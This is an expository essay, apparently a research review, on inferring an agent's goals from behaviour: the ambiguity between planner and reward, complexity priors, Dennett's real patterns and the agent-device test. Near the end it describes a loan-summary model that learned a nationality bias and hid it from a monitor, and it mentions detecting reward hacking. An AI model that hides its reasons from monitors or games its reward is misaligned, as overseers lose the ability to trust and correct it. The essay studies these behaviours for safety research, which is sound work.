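Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by K_L(p, R), its Kolmogorov complexity in a language L. They grant that some languages give the hoped-for result, in which the sensible pair is simpler than the odd ones. For example, a language could encode the sensible pair as "0" and give every other pair an enormously long code. They regard the general question of what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing open problem, so they define reasonableness only as far as their argument requires.

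The definition uses four ways of turning one pair into another. Write π for p(R), the policy that the original pair produces.

- F1 turns (p, R) into (p_π, 0).
- F2 turns (p, R) into (p_g, R_π).
- F3 turns (p, R) into (−p_g, −R_π).
- F4 turns (p, R) into (−p, −R).

All four are built from a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or adding a minus sign, and each of the four can be written in a few lines of an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that looks up the reward of each action and keeps the best so far. A language is c-reasonable if none of the four ever adds more than c bits to the complexity of a pair.

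In a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair compatible with π. Let (p, R) be that simplest pair, and let m be its complexity in bits. F1 turns (p, R) into (p_π, 0) and adds at most c bits, so the complexity of (p_π, 0) is at most m + c. It is also at least m, because (p_π, 0) is compatible with π and no compatible pair is simpler than (p, R). The same argument with F2 or F3 gives these bounds for the other two degenerate pairs.

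The proof for a pair and its negation is just as short. F4 adds at most c bits, so

K_L(−p, −R) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c.

Applying F4 to (−p, −R) brings back (p, R), because the signs cancel, so

K_L(p, R) ≤ K_L(−p, −R) + c.

The two complexities therefore differ by at most c.

The definition does exclude the language that encodes the sensible pair as "0". Suppose someone rigs a machine in the same way as V, so that the pair takes one bit while its negation still takes about a million. That machine is c-reasonable only if c is close to a million. But every reference machine is c-reasonable for some c, because the four transformations are programs of fixed length. Which machines the definition excludes therefore depends on how large a c one accepts, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave that to intuition.

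With c at 20, a difference of c bits could still make the prior favour a goal over its opposite by a million to one. But which of the two it favours depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. Economists usually write down a utility to maximise, while control engineers write down a cost to minimise. In a language with a short word for "minimise" and a short expression for "distance from green", the shortest pair for a green-seeking robot may well be a minimising planner with distance from green as the reward. Read literally as a planner and a reward, this pair describes a robot that wants to be far from green and always picks the worst option. The engineer knows that the number is a cost, but the pair doesn't include that information.

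The arbitrariness of the rigged machines therefore largely disappears here, but this helps the verifier very little. Every language with a small c gives a goal and its opposite nearly the same complexity. A language can separate them by a wide margin only if its c is large, which means that somebody has built the answer into it.

### The part that is a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible planner-reward pair for a human is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. If they are wrong, the sensible pair might be the simplest of all, with the degenerate pairs up to c bits more complex.

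They offer evidence that sensible readings contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A full account of a person's planner would have to give the size of this effect for each kind of purchase, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also depend on who gives it. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, about which choices are rational. Thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

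But even a long sensible pair may be no longer than the shortest program for the policy. For a chess program, a list of moves in every possible position would be astronomically long. A rule for scoring positions, together with a search for moves that lead to high scores, is short, and it is very likely the shortest way to generate the policy. A degenerate pair for the same program would have to contain the scoring rule and the search, plus a wrapper. People may not be built like chess programs, and whether a given neural network is built like one is an empirical question.

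Armstrong and Mindermann have a partial answer. A sensible pair implies a regret for every state, which measures how badly the system is doing there by the standard of its own goal. For the degenerate pairs, regret is the same in every state. The sensible pair therefore settles many facts about bias that the policy alone leaves open, and they expect specifying those facts to take extra bits. It may take very few if the shortest program for the policy already uses a goal and a search, as in chess. Even then, the proof about negation holds, and a chess program that has the goal of losing and searches for the moves that serve that goal worst is at most c bits longer.

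The argument applies less readily to physics, where few people conclude that simplicity is useless. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, and one could build degenerate pairs there too, such as empty initial conditions with a law that lists everything that happens. But physicists can set up new initial conditions in a laboratory and see what happens under the same laws, whereas a verifier can't put a new reward function into an old planner and see what policy comes out. Retraining a network on a different reward comes closest, but it may change the planner as well.

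### Counting running time

Some degenerate pairs seem to waste computation, so a measure that penalises computing time might rule them out. For example, the greedy planner evaluates the reward of every available action before choosing one, and computing R_π requires running the whole policy each time. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalise running time. Both start with the combined length of the planner's and reward's programs. One adds the running time, and the other adds its logarithm.

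Neither measure helps. The indifferent planner with zero reward runs π once and ignores the reward, so it is about as fast as the policy itself. For the greedy pair with two actions, the running time roughly doubles, which adds only about one bit under the logarithmic measure. For the stricter measure, the paper sketches a trick that works if planners may read the source code of reward functions. The planner checks whether the code has the form "1 if π would do this, otherwise 0". If so, it runs π once and does what π does.

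Limiting only the reward's complexity fails because a reward of zero is as simple as a reward can be, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is very short. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but probably not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy planner in the rest.

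### Fixing the planner

Most inverse reinforcement learning avoids these problems by assuming a particular planner in advance, as do tests that compare an agent with a mere device. A common choice is noisy rationality, where better actions are more likely but any action is possible. Once the planner is fixed, a goal and its opposite lead to different behaviour, so data can distinguish them.

The drawback is that assuming the wrong planner can lead to inferring the wrong goal, and more data can make the error worse. In the three-junction example, suppose the verifier considers only two goals, green and the corner, gives them even odds, and assumes that the agent takes the better path nine times in ten. After one visit to each junction, the odds are 9 to 1 for green. If the agent has instead made two visits to lit junctions and four to the dim one, the odds are 81 to 1 for the corner, and every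 further visit to the dim junction multiplies them by nine. The agent's mistake is systematic, so it doesn't average out. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this problem for people, whose errors are often systematic too.

One can also let the planner vary within limits. Some researchers infer preferences together with particular biases, such as overvaluing the near future. This works to the extent that the biases they consider include those the system actually has.

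### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and cannot be learned from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. One example is the assumption that paying more after seeing large numbers, known as anchoring, is a mistake rather than a preference.

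In a reply to a reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong argued that a few obvious assumptions of this kind would not be enough for a verifier. The reader thought they would be. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of using the knife for self-harm, which seemed enough to rule out the reading on which people always act against their wishes. Armstrong replied that any particular bad reading is easy to discard, but that many others remain that are simpler than the right one, and that a verifier who excluded them all would have specified the right answer by hand.

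I think both have a point, as the reader's example does dispose of a large class of readings at once.

Eating a sandwich is evidence of wanting it only if we already assume that people mostly do what they want. Behaviour alone can't provide the single bit of information needed to choose between a goal and its opposite.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and an algorithm generalises from the labels. It can then use everything people have written about each other, from psychology papers to novels. Without the labels, those texts are only more behaviour, which the algorithm could explain by assuming that the writers were perfectly rational and had some reason to write them.

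In the pessimistic scenario, the three categories are too tangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally closer to a taste than to biases such as hindsight bias. The algorithm's categories would then match ours on the labelled examples but differ on others. A more intelligent algorithm wouldn't solve this, just as AIXI would fail to classify images if its labels were wrong.

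### Looking at the algorithm inside

A policy records only what a system does, so two different programs can have the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money.

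She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his manner that he has the four tens. As *Poker example* puts it, her move constrains the combination of her beliefs and preferences, but neither separately.

Alice's goal might be identifiable from her program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* works through more cases of algorithms with the same outputs but different goals.

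This depends on the names in the program meaning what they seem to mean. If someone renames the variable in the second version from "chance of winning" to "chance of losing", the program runs as before, but it now appears to belong to a woman who wants money and calls when she is unlikely to lose. The same ambiguity about the minus sign now appears inside the code. A verifier could run the program on many hands and check whether the number rises when Alice wins or when she loses. This is evidence of what the variable means, but it assumes that her estimates are roughly accurate, which is again an assumption about her rationality. A neural network has no variable names, so the verifier has to begin with this test.

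Even a complete and clearly labelled program sometimes doesn't determine the agent's goal. Armstrong describes an agent whose whole algorithm is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to keep pressing a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The switch might be like coercive brain surgery on an agent that wants the first button pressed, it might free an agent that always wanted the second pressed, or it might change what the agent enjoys. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* makes a similar complaint about looking for smaller preferences inside the brain, arguing that the impossibility result applies to them as well unless someone has an algorithm for identifying them.

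### Rewards inferred from language models

Researchers have nevertheless begun to infer reward functions from language models, with some success. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, then tried to recover the training reward from the models' outputs. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger.

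Sixty rounds of fitting on the smaller model gave sixty different reward functions. Several did about equally well, although some heavily punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Some of these differences may not matter, since adding a constant turns a penalty for toxic text into a bonus for everything else. Joselowitz and colleagues consider the variety a strength because a practitioner can choose the version that suits the task. This is convenient for training a new model, but it means that a verifier's verdict depends partly on which version the practitioner chooses.

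Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They train an "expert" version of a baseline model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the source of reward. Both models then continue the same prompts, generating about 20 tokens for each. The researchers treat the expert's continuation as preferred to the baseline's and infer which rewards would explain that preference.

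The reward of a text o is θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that the language model itself computes from the text, averaged over its tokens and then frozen. The weights θ say how much each number counts. Before seeing any data, every weight has a normal distribution centred on zero, all with the same spread. The probability that the expert prefers text o⁺ to text o⁻ is

σ(α θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))),

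where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and α is a fixed number that says how reliably the expert follows its reward.

The inferred reward ranked the expert's text higher in 75 per cent of held-out pairs from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77 per cent from one with 8 billion. On a second task, helpfulness, it did so in about 73 per cent of pairs for both models. Bou and colleagues also trained the baseline model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first of five rounds of data, the model produced evasive fragments such as "Edit. And". With the reward from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier.

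The formula is ambiguous between a goal and its opposite, because reversing the sign of α and of every weight in θ leaves each probability unchanged. The prior doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since a normal distribution centred on zero gives θ and −θ equal density. The model might like harmless text and choose well, or like toxic text and reliably choose badly. Only the decision to make α positive excludes the second reading. That decision is reasonable here, because the researchers trained the expert themselves by a method that increases reward. But this supports a claim about the reward used in training, and the CoinRun agent shows that a system can learn a different goal.

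The list φ(o) serves as the description language, and under this prior a reward is simple if it needs only small weights. For example, swearing and a hostile tone might always occur together in the data, while the model records swearing in one number and hostility in ten identical ones. To change the reward by 5 when each number changes by 1, swearing needs a single weight of 5, while hostility needs ten weights of 0.5. If the prior has a spread of 1, it gives the hostility weights about 77,000 times the density of the swearing weight. Another encoder could reverse this preference. Bou and colleagues rescale each number to a common range, but that doesn't affect how many numbers record a property.

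Bou and colleagues report that the distribution over rewards became far narrower when they updated it over five rounds instead of one, and they take this as evidence that the ambiguity shrinks. Accuracy on pairs barely changed, going from 76.0 to 75.2 per cent. A narrow distribution shows that few weightings of these features still fit. The method excluded rewards that no weighting of the features can express, and it assumed a fixed planner throughout. Bou and colleagues list the linear form and the dependence on the features among the method's limitations.

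*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that models from psychology could be used to test learned rewards under different assumptions about how an agent thinks, which amounts to varying the planner. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in ways its trainers didn't intend.

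Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, change the description language to program code. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and an evolutionary search improves them until they fit the recorded behaviour of expert agents in simulated robotics, grid worlds and phone apps. A verifier can read such a reward line by line, which is not possible with a list of weights. When there are many tasks, the method also builds a library of reward code, which shortens the description of any goal that can reuse it.

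## Deciding whether a system is an agent or a device

All of these methods assume that the system has a reward function to find. But a falling stone has no goal worth mentioning, and a language model that gives a suspicious answer may only be showing a reflex learned in training. A verifier may therefore have to decide whether a system has a goal before asking which one. One proposal is to compare the shortest description of the system that mentions a goal with the shortest one that doesn't. The choice of description language can then affect whether the system counts as having a goal.

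### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The idea goes back to *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991), which defends interpretationism against the complaint that beliefs and desires must be either objects in the brain or fictions. Dennett starts with six frames of black and white dots, each with ten rows of ninety. Each frame began as five black bars on white. A program then changed some of the dots at random, very few in one frame and so many in another that no bars are visible. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise takes far fewer, because the sender can describe the bars and list the changed dots. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find that description.

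The choice of code matters even here. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, there are 225 exceptions. Naming each one by its position takes 10 bits, so listing them all takes 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to send the whole frame dot by dot. Another code numbers every possible set of 225 dots out of 900 and sends the number of the right set, which takes about 725 bits. Describing the frame as bars with exceptions is therefore shorter only with the second code. Dennett asks only for some shorter description, so the bars count as real, but applying his test still requires specifying which languages that description may use.

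Dennett extends his argument from dots to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and so can play chess. An observer who knows only the rule has to calculate the states of trillions of cells over many generations to predict the next move. One who assumes that the arrangement is trying to checkmate its opponent can often guess the move in a few seconds. The guess will sometimes be wrong, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less work. For Dennett, the goal of winning is real in the same way as the bars.

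Two such descriptions can be equally good. Dennett imagines two people who interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires differently, each dismissing some of her actions as noise. They may predict her equally well for many years and still disagree about a crucial decision. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right, in which case the choice of pattern is "up to the observer". An auditor can't choose so freely, because the crucial decision may be the one the auditor needs to predict.

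### Shorter in which language

In a footnote, Dennett considers whether someone could cheat by calling the six frames A to F and sending a single letter instead of 900 bits. But a general system needs a name for every possible frame, and there are 2^900 of them, so some names must be as long as the frames. More exactly, Kraft's inequality implies that in any one language, at most one frame in 1,024 can have a description of 890 bits or fewer, so no language can make every frame look patterned.

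The limit doesn't determine which frames get the short descriptions. Petersen (2018) points out in *Composition as pattern* that any finite string has a one-bit description on some universal machine, built the same way as U_bad. Even the frame that looks like pure noise would be a real pattern on such a machine. Petersen adds that Dennett either didn't notice this problem or chose not to address it.

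Petersen uses real patterns to explain why a cat and a table are each an object while the two together are not. Compressibility is relative to a machine, but Petersen replies that some machines are more natural than others. Petersen also replies that this relativity may be as harmless as that of velocity, which always depends on a frame of reference that people rarely need to mention. What observers can compress depends on how their brains or computers work, not on their opinions, so they can still be mistaken about it. People have similar brains, and tables are so compressible that everyone agrees about them.

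This reply works for tables because the saving in description length is huge. But "reach green" and "reach the north-east corner" differ in length by only a few bits, and people with similar brains could still disagree about which is shorter.

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, starts from the related puzzle that one can pair the successive states of a rock with the steps of any program and claim that the rock is running it. Millhouse requires an interpretation to map physical states to program states and physical interventions to program inputs. The physical system must also have a counterpart to what the program would do given other inputs. Among the interpretations that meet these requirements, the best is the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

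Millhouse later applied the same idea to Dennett's patterns. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Millhouse holds that compressibility alone is not enough to make a pattern real. A summary by Geometry Matters adds Millhouse's further condition that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it needs. For goals, this would mean counting the length of a description of what in the world counts as "green", as well as the length of the goal itself. Giving a complicated goal a one-bit name would then not shorten the total, because the interpretation would have to spell out what the name stands for.

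The complexity of an interpretation also depends on a reference machine. The choice of machine hardly matters for the rock, because an interpretation that pairs the rock's states one by one with the steps of a program is extremely long on any reasonable machine. But the interpretations of "green" and "corner" are both short, so Millhouse's criterion doesn't settle the verifier's original choice between them.

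In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) entirely rejects short description as a test of whether a pattern is real. Any set of data can be written as the sum of a freely chosen pattern and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the same measurements of sea level and trace them to the earth's rotation, uneven gravity, tides and currents. How well one pattern compresses the data depends on everything else that affects the data. McAllister argues that changing those other causes could make a bogus pattern compress the data better than a real one, even though the cause of the real one was still at work. McAllister concludes that all patterns are equally real.

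Applied to goals, this argument would make "wants green" and "wants the corner" both true of the maze agent, along with countless other goals, which doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. McAllister accepts, however, that some patterns fit new data as well as they fitted the old while others don't, and a verifier can use that difference. The argument is still a good reason not to trust the shortest description of a single set of runs. In mazes full of obstacles, an agent that wants green may take a path that is easier to describe in terms of corners.

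### The agent-device test

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. The paper calls a system a device if it is best described directly by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if it is best described by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the long list of apparently arbitrary numbers needed to describe it as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

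The test compares two mixtures, which are weighted averages of hypotheses. Each device d has a weight w_d, each goal u has a weight w_u, and the weights in each mixture sum to 1:

M_device = Σ w_d × P(actions | inputs, d)

M_agent = Σ w_u × P(actions | inputs, u).

Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal prior probability. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | run) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent).

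The test used a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four balloons, one each in red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, so there was no hidden truth about its goal to discover.

A device is a table that assigns an action to each context. The context consists of the triangle's last move and what it now faces, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 contexts and 4^24 possible tables, or about 280 trillion. Devices may also act partly at random, so the mixture estimates the probability of each action from the triangle's earlier moves. If the triangle has been in a context N times and chose a certain action n of those times, the mixture gives that action a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 4) the next time. Each action therefore has a probability of 1/4 on the first visit to a context.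 If the triangle always chooses the same action there, that action's probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on.

The agent mixture contains only four goals, one for each balloon, each weighted 1/4. For each goal, the researchers find the optimal moves from every cell. The agent makes an optimal move with probability 1 − ε and another move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all error rates ε from 0 to 1. A sequence of T moves, each the only optimal move for a goal, therefore has probability 1/(T + 1) under that goal.

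The table below gives the negative natural logarithm of a run's probability under each mixture, so a lower score is better. The last column is calculated from the difference between the scores.

| Run | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | About 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
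| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | About 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

The low device score for circling is easy to reproduce. A triangle that circles in the open uses four contexts about six times each and always does the same thing in a given context. The actions in each context have a probability of 1/84, so the four contexts together give a score of 4 × ln 84, or about 17.7. No balloon explains the circling, so the agent mixture counts much of it as error.

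For the wall-follower, the printed posteriors don't match the likelihoods. The negative log probability that it is an agent should be 45.55 − 20.09 = 25.46, but the paper gives 17.24. The wall-follower is classified as a device with either value.

The result for the random run depends heavily on which hypotheses the mixtures include. A hypothesis that each move is chosen at random from four equally likely options would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which beats both the device and the agent mixtures. The test gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device because it compares only those two mixtures, and both explain the run poorly.

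### When a richer list of goals reverses the verdict

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The device mixture scores 64.49, while the agent mixture scores 92.14 because no single target balloon explains both halves of the journey. The odds are therefore about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device.

Orseau and colleagues then let agents change their goals. At step t, the agent switches to another goal with probability 1/(t + 1), so switches become rarer as the run goes on. With this change, the agent mixture scores 30.30, and the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The triangle's moves are the same as before, but the language for describing agents can now express pursuing one balloon and then another.

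The addition carries only a small penalty when an agent never switches goals, at most ln(t + 1) by step t. Orseau and colleagues also have an independent reason for it, since earlier research found that people often change goals halfway through a journey. The new prior is more reasonable than the old one for most agents. But a verifier who had stopped at the old prior would have reached a trillion-to-one verdict with no sign that anything was wrong.

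The wall-follower invites a similar addition. Orseau and colleagues note that one may be tempted to say that it "wants to avoid walls", but none of their four goals mentions walls. Suppose that we add a fifth goal, "stay beside a wall", with a reward for every step that ends next to one. Each goal's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/5. If all T moves in the run are optimal for the new goal, and k moves would have been equally good at each step, the agent mixture scores about

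ln 5 + ln(T + 1) + T ln k.

Orseau and colleagues don't state the length of the run, so the table assumes 30 steps.

| Equally good moves at each step | Agent | Odds, with the device at 20.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.04 | About 3.4 million to 1 for agent |
| 2 | 25.84 | About 310 to 1 for device |
| 3 | 38.00 | About 60 million to 1 for device |

Taken literally, the goal "stay beside a wall" belongs in the last row. Along a straight wall, the triangle can go forward, go back or bump into the wall, and all three moves leave it beside the wall. The goal improves the agent mixture's score but doesn't explain why the triangle keeps going forward, so the triangle still counts as a device. The goal "go round the room along the walls in one direction" belongs in the first row because it allows only one good move at each step. With this goal, the triangle counts as an agent.

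With equal weights, this more exact goal has the same prior weight as "reach the red balloon". A prior that penalizes longer descriptions could give it less weight, and a penalty of about 22 extra bits would make the system count as a device again. The choice of description language entirely determines whether going round a room takes 22 more bits to describe than reaching a balloon.

### Allowing every goal and every device

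Orseau and colleagues also consider universal priors over all computable devices and all computable reward functions. With these priors, nobody has to choose which goals to list, but the verdict still depends on the reference machine. A device can consist of a planner with a goal written into it, so describing an agent as a device takes only as many bits as describing its goal plus an interpreter, the program that does the planning. If the interpreter takes ℓ bits, the evidence can never favour "agent" over "device" by more than 2^ℓ to 1, however long the system pursues its goal. On a machine with a built-in planner, ℓ is close to zero, so the system's behaviour could never be strong evidence of agency.

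Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes devices for computing time, since planning is slow. The agent mixture is not penalized for its planning, so this has the opposite problem that everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length, so that a goal u of length ℓ(u) has weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). For a goal of 40 bits, that changes the odds by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. They offer doubling only as an example, and the theory does not determine the factor.

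"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" describes its result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. The test therefore works well for determining what a given observer should conclude. Two verifiers who disagree would have to agree on their lists of devices and goals before the test could settle their disagreement.

### Two other definitions that weigh goals by simplicity

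The agent-device test assumes that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings and identified its inputs and outputs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, does without this assumption. Oesterheld wants to define what would be good for everything that has preferences, in a world that consists only of cells like those in the Game of Life. Any group of cells might have preferences. For a group s at a certain time and a utility function u, which scores whole histories of the world,

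P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put s there. These probabilities sum to 1 over all the groups that could have been in that place, so P(s | u) is small if almost any group would serve u. For instance, entropy increases nearly everywhere, so a group of cells that increases entropy doesn't necessarily have that as its goal.

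The choice of description language affects P(u), the prior over utility functions. Oesterheld calls this prior "ultimately subjective" and suggests a universal prior over all computable utility functions, which measures their length in "some programming language". P(s | u) also requires a choice, because philosophers disagree about what a rational chooser would do.

The choice of language has moral consequences. Oesterheld defines the welfare of s as the sum of all the utility functions it might have, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that the maze agent's only candidate goals are green and the corner, that both fit equally well, and that each gives a utility of 1 if the agent reaches the place and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent reaches green but never the corner, its welfare is 512/513, or about 0.998, in language A and about 0.002 in language B. Oesterheld also holds that there is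 no actual utility function behind the estimate, only the cells themselves, so neither figure is closer to a true value.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, compares a policy's success with the complexity of the utility function. In outline, the score of a utility function U for a policy π is

−log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π, judged by U) − K(U).

Suppose that one random policy in 2^20, or about a million, reaches green as reliably as the maze agent does. The goal of reaching green then scores 20 bits for success. Its description takes 3 bits in language A and 12 in language B, so its net score is 17 bits in A and 8 in B. In the training mazes, the goal of reaching the corner also scores 20 bits for success, but its net score is 8 bits in A and 17 in B.

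The choice of language may also affect the score through the distribution of random policies. If all policies are equally likely, the goal "do exactly what this system does" gets an enormous score for success, because almost no random policy copies the system's every move. If shorter policies are more likely, about one random policy in 2^K(π) copies the system, where K(π) is the length in bits of the shortest description of its policy π. The goal then scores about K(π) bits for success. Describing the goal also takes about K(π) bits, because the description contains the whole policy, so subtracting its length leaves a net score of about zero.

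Kosoy's comparison can therefore exclude one of the degenerate readings that troubled Armstrong and Mindermann. "Wants not to do what it does" fails too, since the system never succeeds by that standard. The comparison does this by assuming that a system is good at getting what it wants, which is an assumption about the planner. The prior over policies and the measure of complexity must also use similar languages, or the two K(π) terms no longer cancel.

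### Measuring goal-directedness in AI systems

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) was an early attempt to make such definitions practical. It measures how well a proposed utility function predicts a system's behaviour, following Dennett's view that a goal is worth attributing if it helps with prediction. The method takes the researcher's set of proposed utility functions as given, so a system with a goal outside that set can appear to have no goal.

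Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that was easier to compute and didn't name a particular goal. They compare ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick a policy completely at random. The second is to pick a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The third is the same as the second but uses a sparse reward function, which is close to zero in most states. They call a policy goal-directed to the extent that starting from a reward function is more likely to produce it than picking at random, or that a sparse reward function is more likely to produce it than a dense one.

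The researchers tested this in 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. They found an optimal policy for a reward function in half of the environments, used random policies in the other half, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which the more goal-directed policies did less often. They also trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token, to represent dense rewards, and others from only one or ten random tokens, to represent sparse rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activations could still rank the versions by sparseness when the researchers trained those versions on a different set of problems.

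Xu and Rivera treat every reward function definable on the chosen states and transitions as a candidate goal. Preferring sparse reward functions is a preference for simplicity, and which functions count as sparse depends on how the researcher divides the world into states. The goal "reach green" rewards one state if the states are colours, but 500 if they are positions in a field with 500 green squares. Xu and Rivera mention that one could instead sample rewards from a simplicity prior, as Kosoy does, but that prior again depends on the choice of reference machine.

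In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square in a grid, one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which had sides of 7 to 15 cells and ranged from open floor to dense mazes.

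The model's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. All of its moves were optimal on open floor, compared with 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against rival goals such as "go to the top right corner", which would have produced different results after a reflection.

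Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, and the model picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs.

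Both routes were optimal, so choosing the one with the key didn't count as a mistake. The share of optimal moves was slightly higher than in matching grids without a key, at 76.0 per cent against 74.3. Arghal and colleagues assume a single goal, reaching the square named in the prompt, and measure how closely the model's behaviour fits it. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of its training, perhaps from text about games. A verifier might attribute a second goal to the model, "collect keys on the way". Whether that goal explains enough moves to justify its extra length depends partly on how many bits it takes to express "key" in the description language.

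Some of the model's mistakes may come from false beliefs about the grid rather than from another goal. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read the contents of each cell from the model's activations. The better kind of probe identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the map the probe recovered. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the recovered map.

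This is better than assuming a fixed error rate, because it gives a reason for particular mistakes. But the probes could only output the labels the researchers gave them: agent, goal, wall, open floor and padding. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes read. Arghal and colleagues changed the activations directly, but this affected the model's choice of move only when they changed all the layers at once.

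Researchers who study deception also have to tell agents from devices. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias against applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe those applicants more critically without mentioning their nationality. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but they want further evidence.

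They recommend changing what the model believes and watching whether its behaviour changes too. For example, a verifier could tell the loan model that nobody is monitoring its summaries. If the model was hiding its reasons, it might start to mention nationality, whereas a habit of leaving it out would probably continue. The test works only if the model believes the verifier, and Smith and colleagues show that it can be hard to establish what a language model believes. They think the beliefs and goals of current models may be underdetermined, in which case more than one description would fit the results of even a full set of such tests.

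## The search for a machine-independent measure of simplicity

Whether verifiers are comparing two goals or comparing agents with devices, they still have to choose a reference machine. Müller looked for a way to avoid that choice by averaging over all universal machines. If μ(U) is the weight of machine U, and P_U(x) is the probability that U prints x on random input, then the machine-independent probability of x would be

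P(x) = Σ μ(U) × P_U(x).

The average depends on how the machines are weighted. Arbitrary weights don't remove the dependence on a choice of machine, because Young proved that any such average is itself the universal prior of one particular machine. Müller therefore wanted to derive the weights from facts about the machines themselves.

### Machines that imitate one another at random

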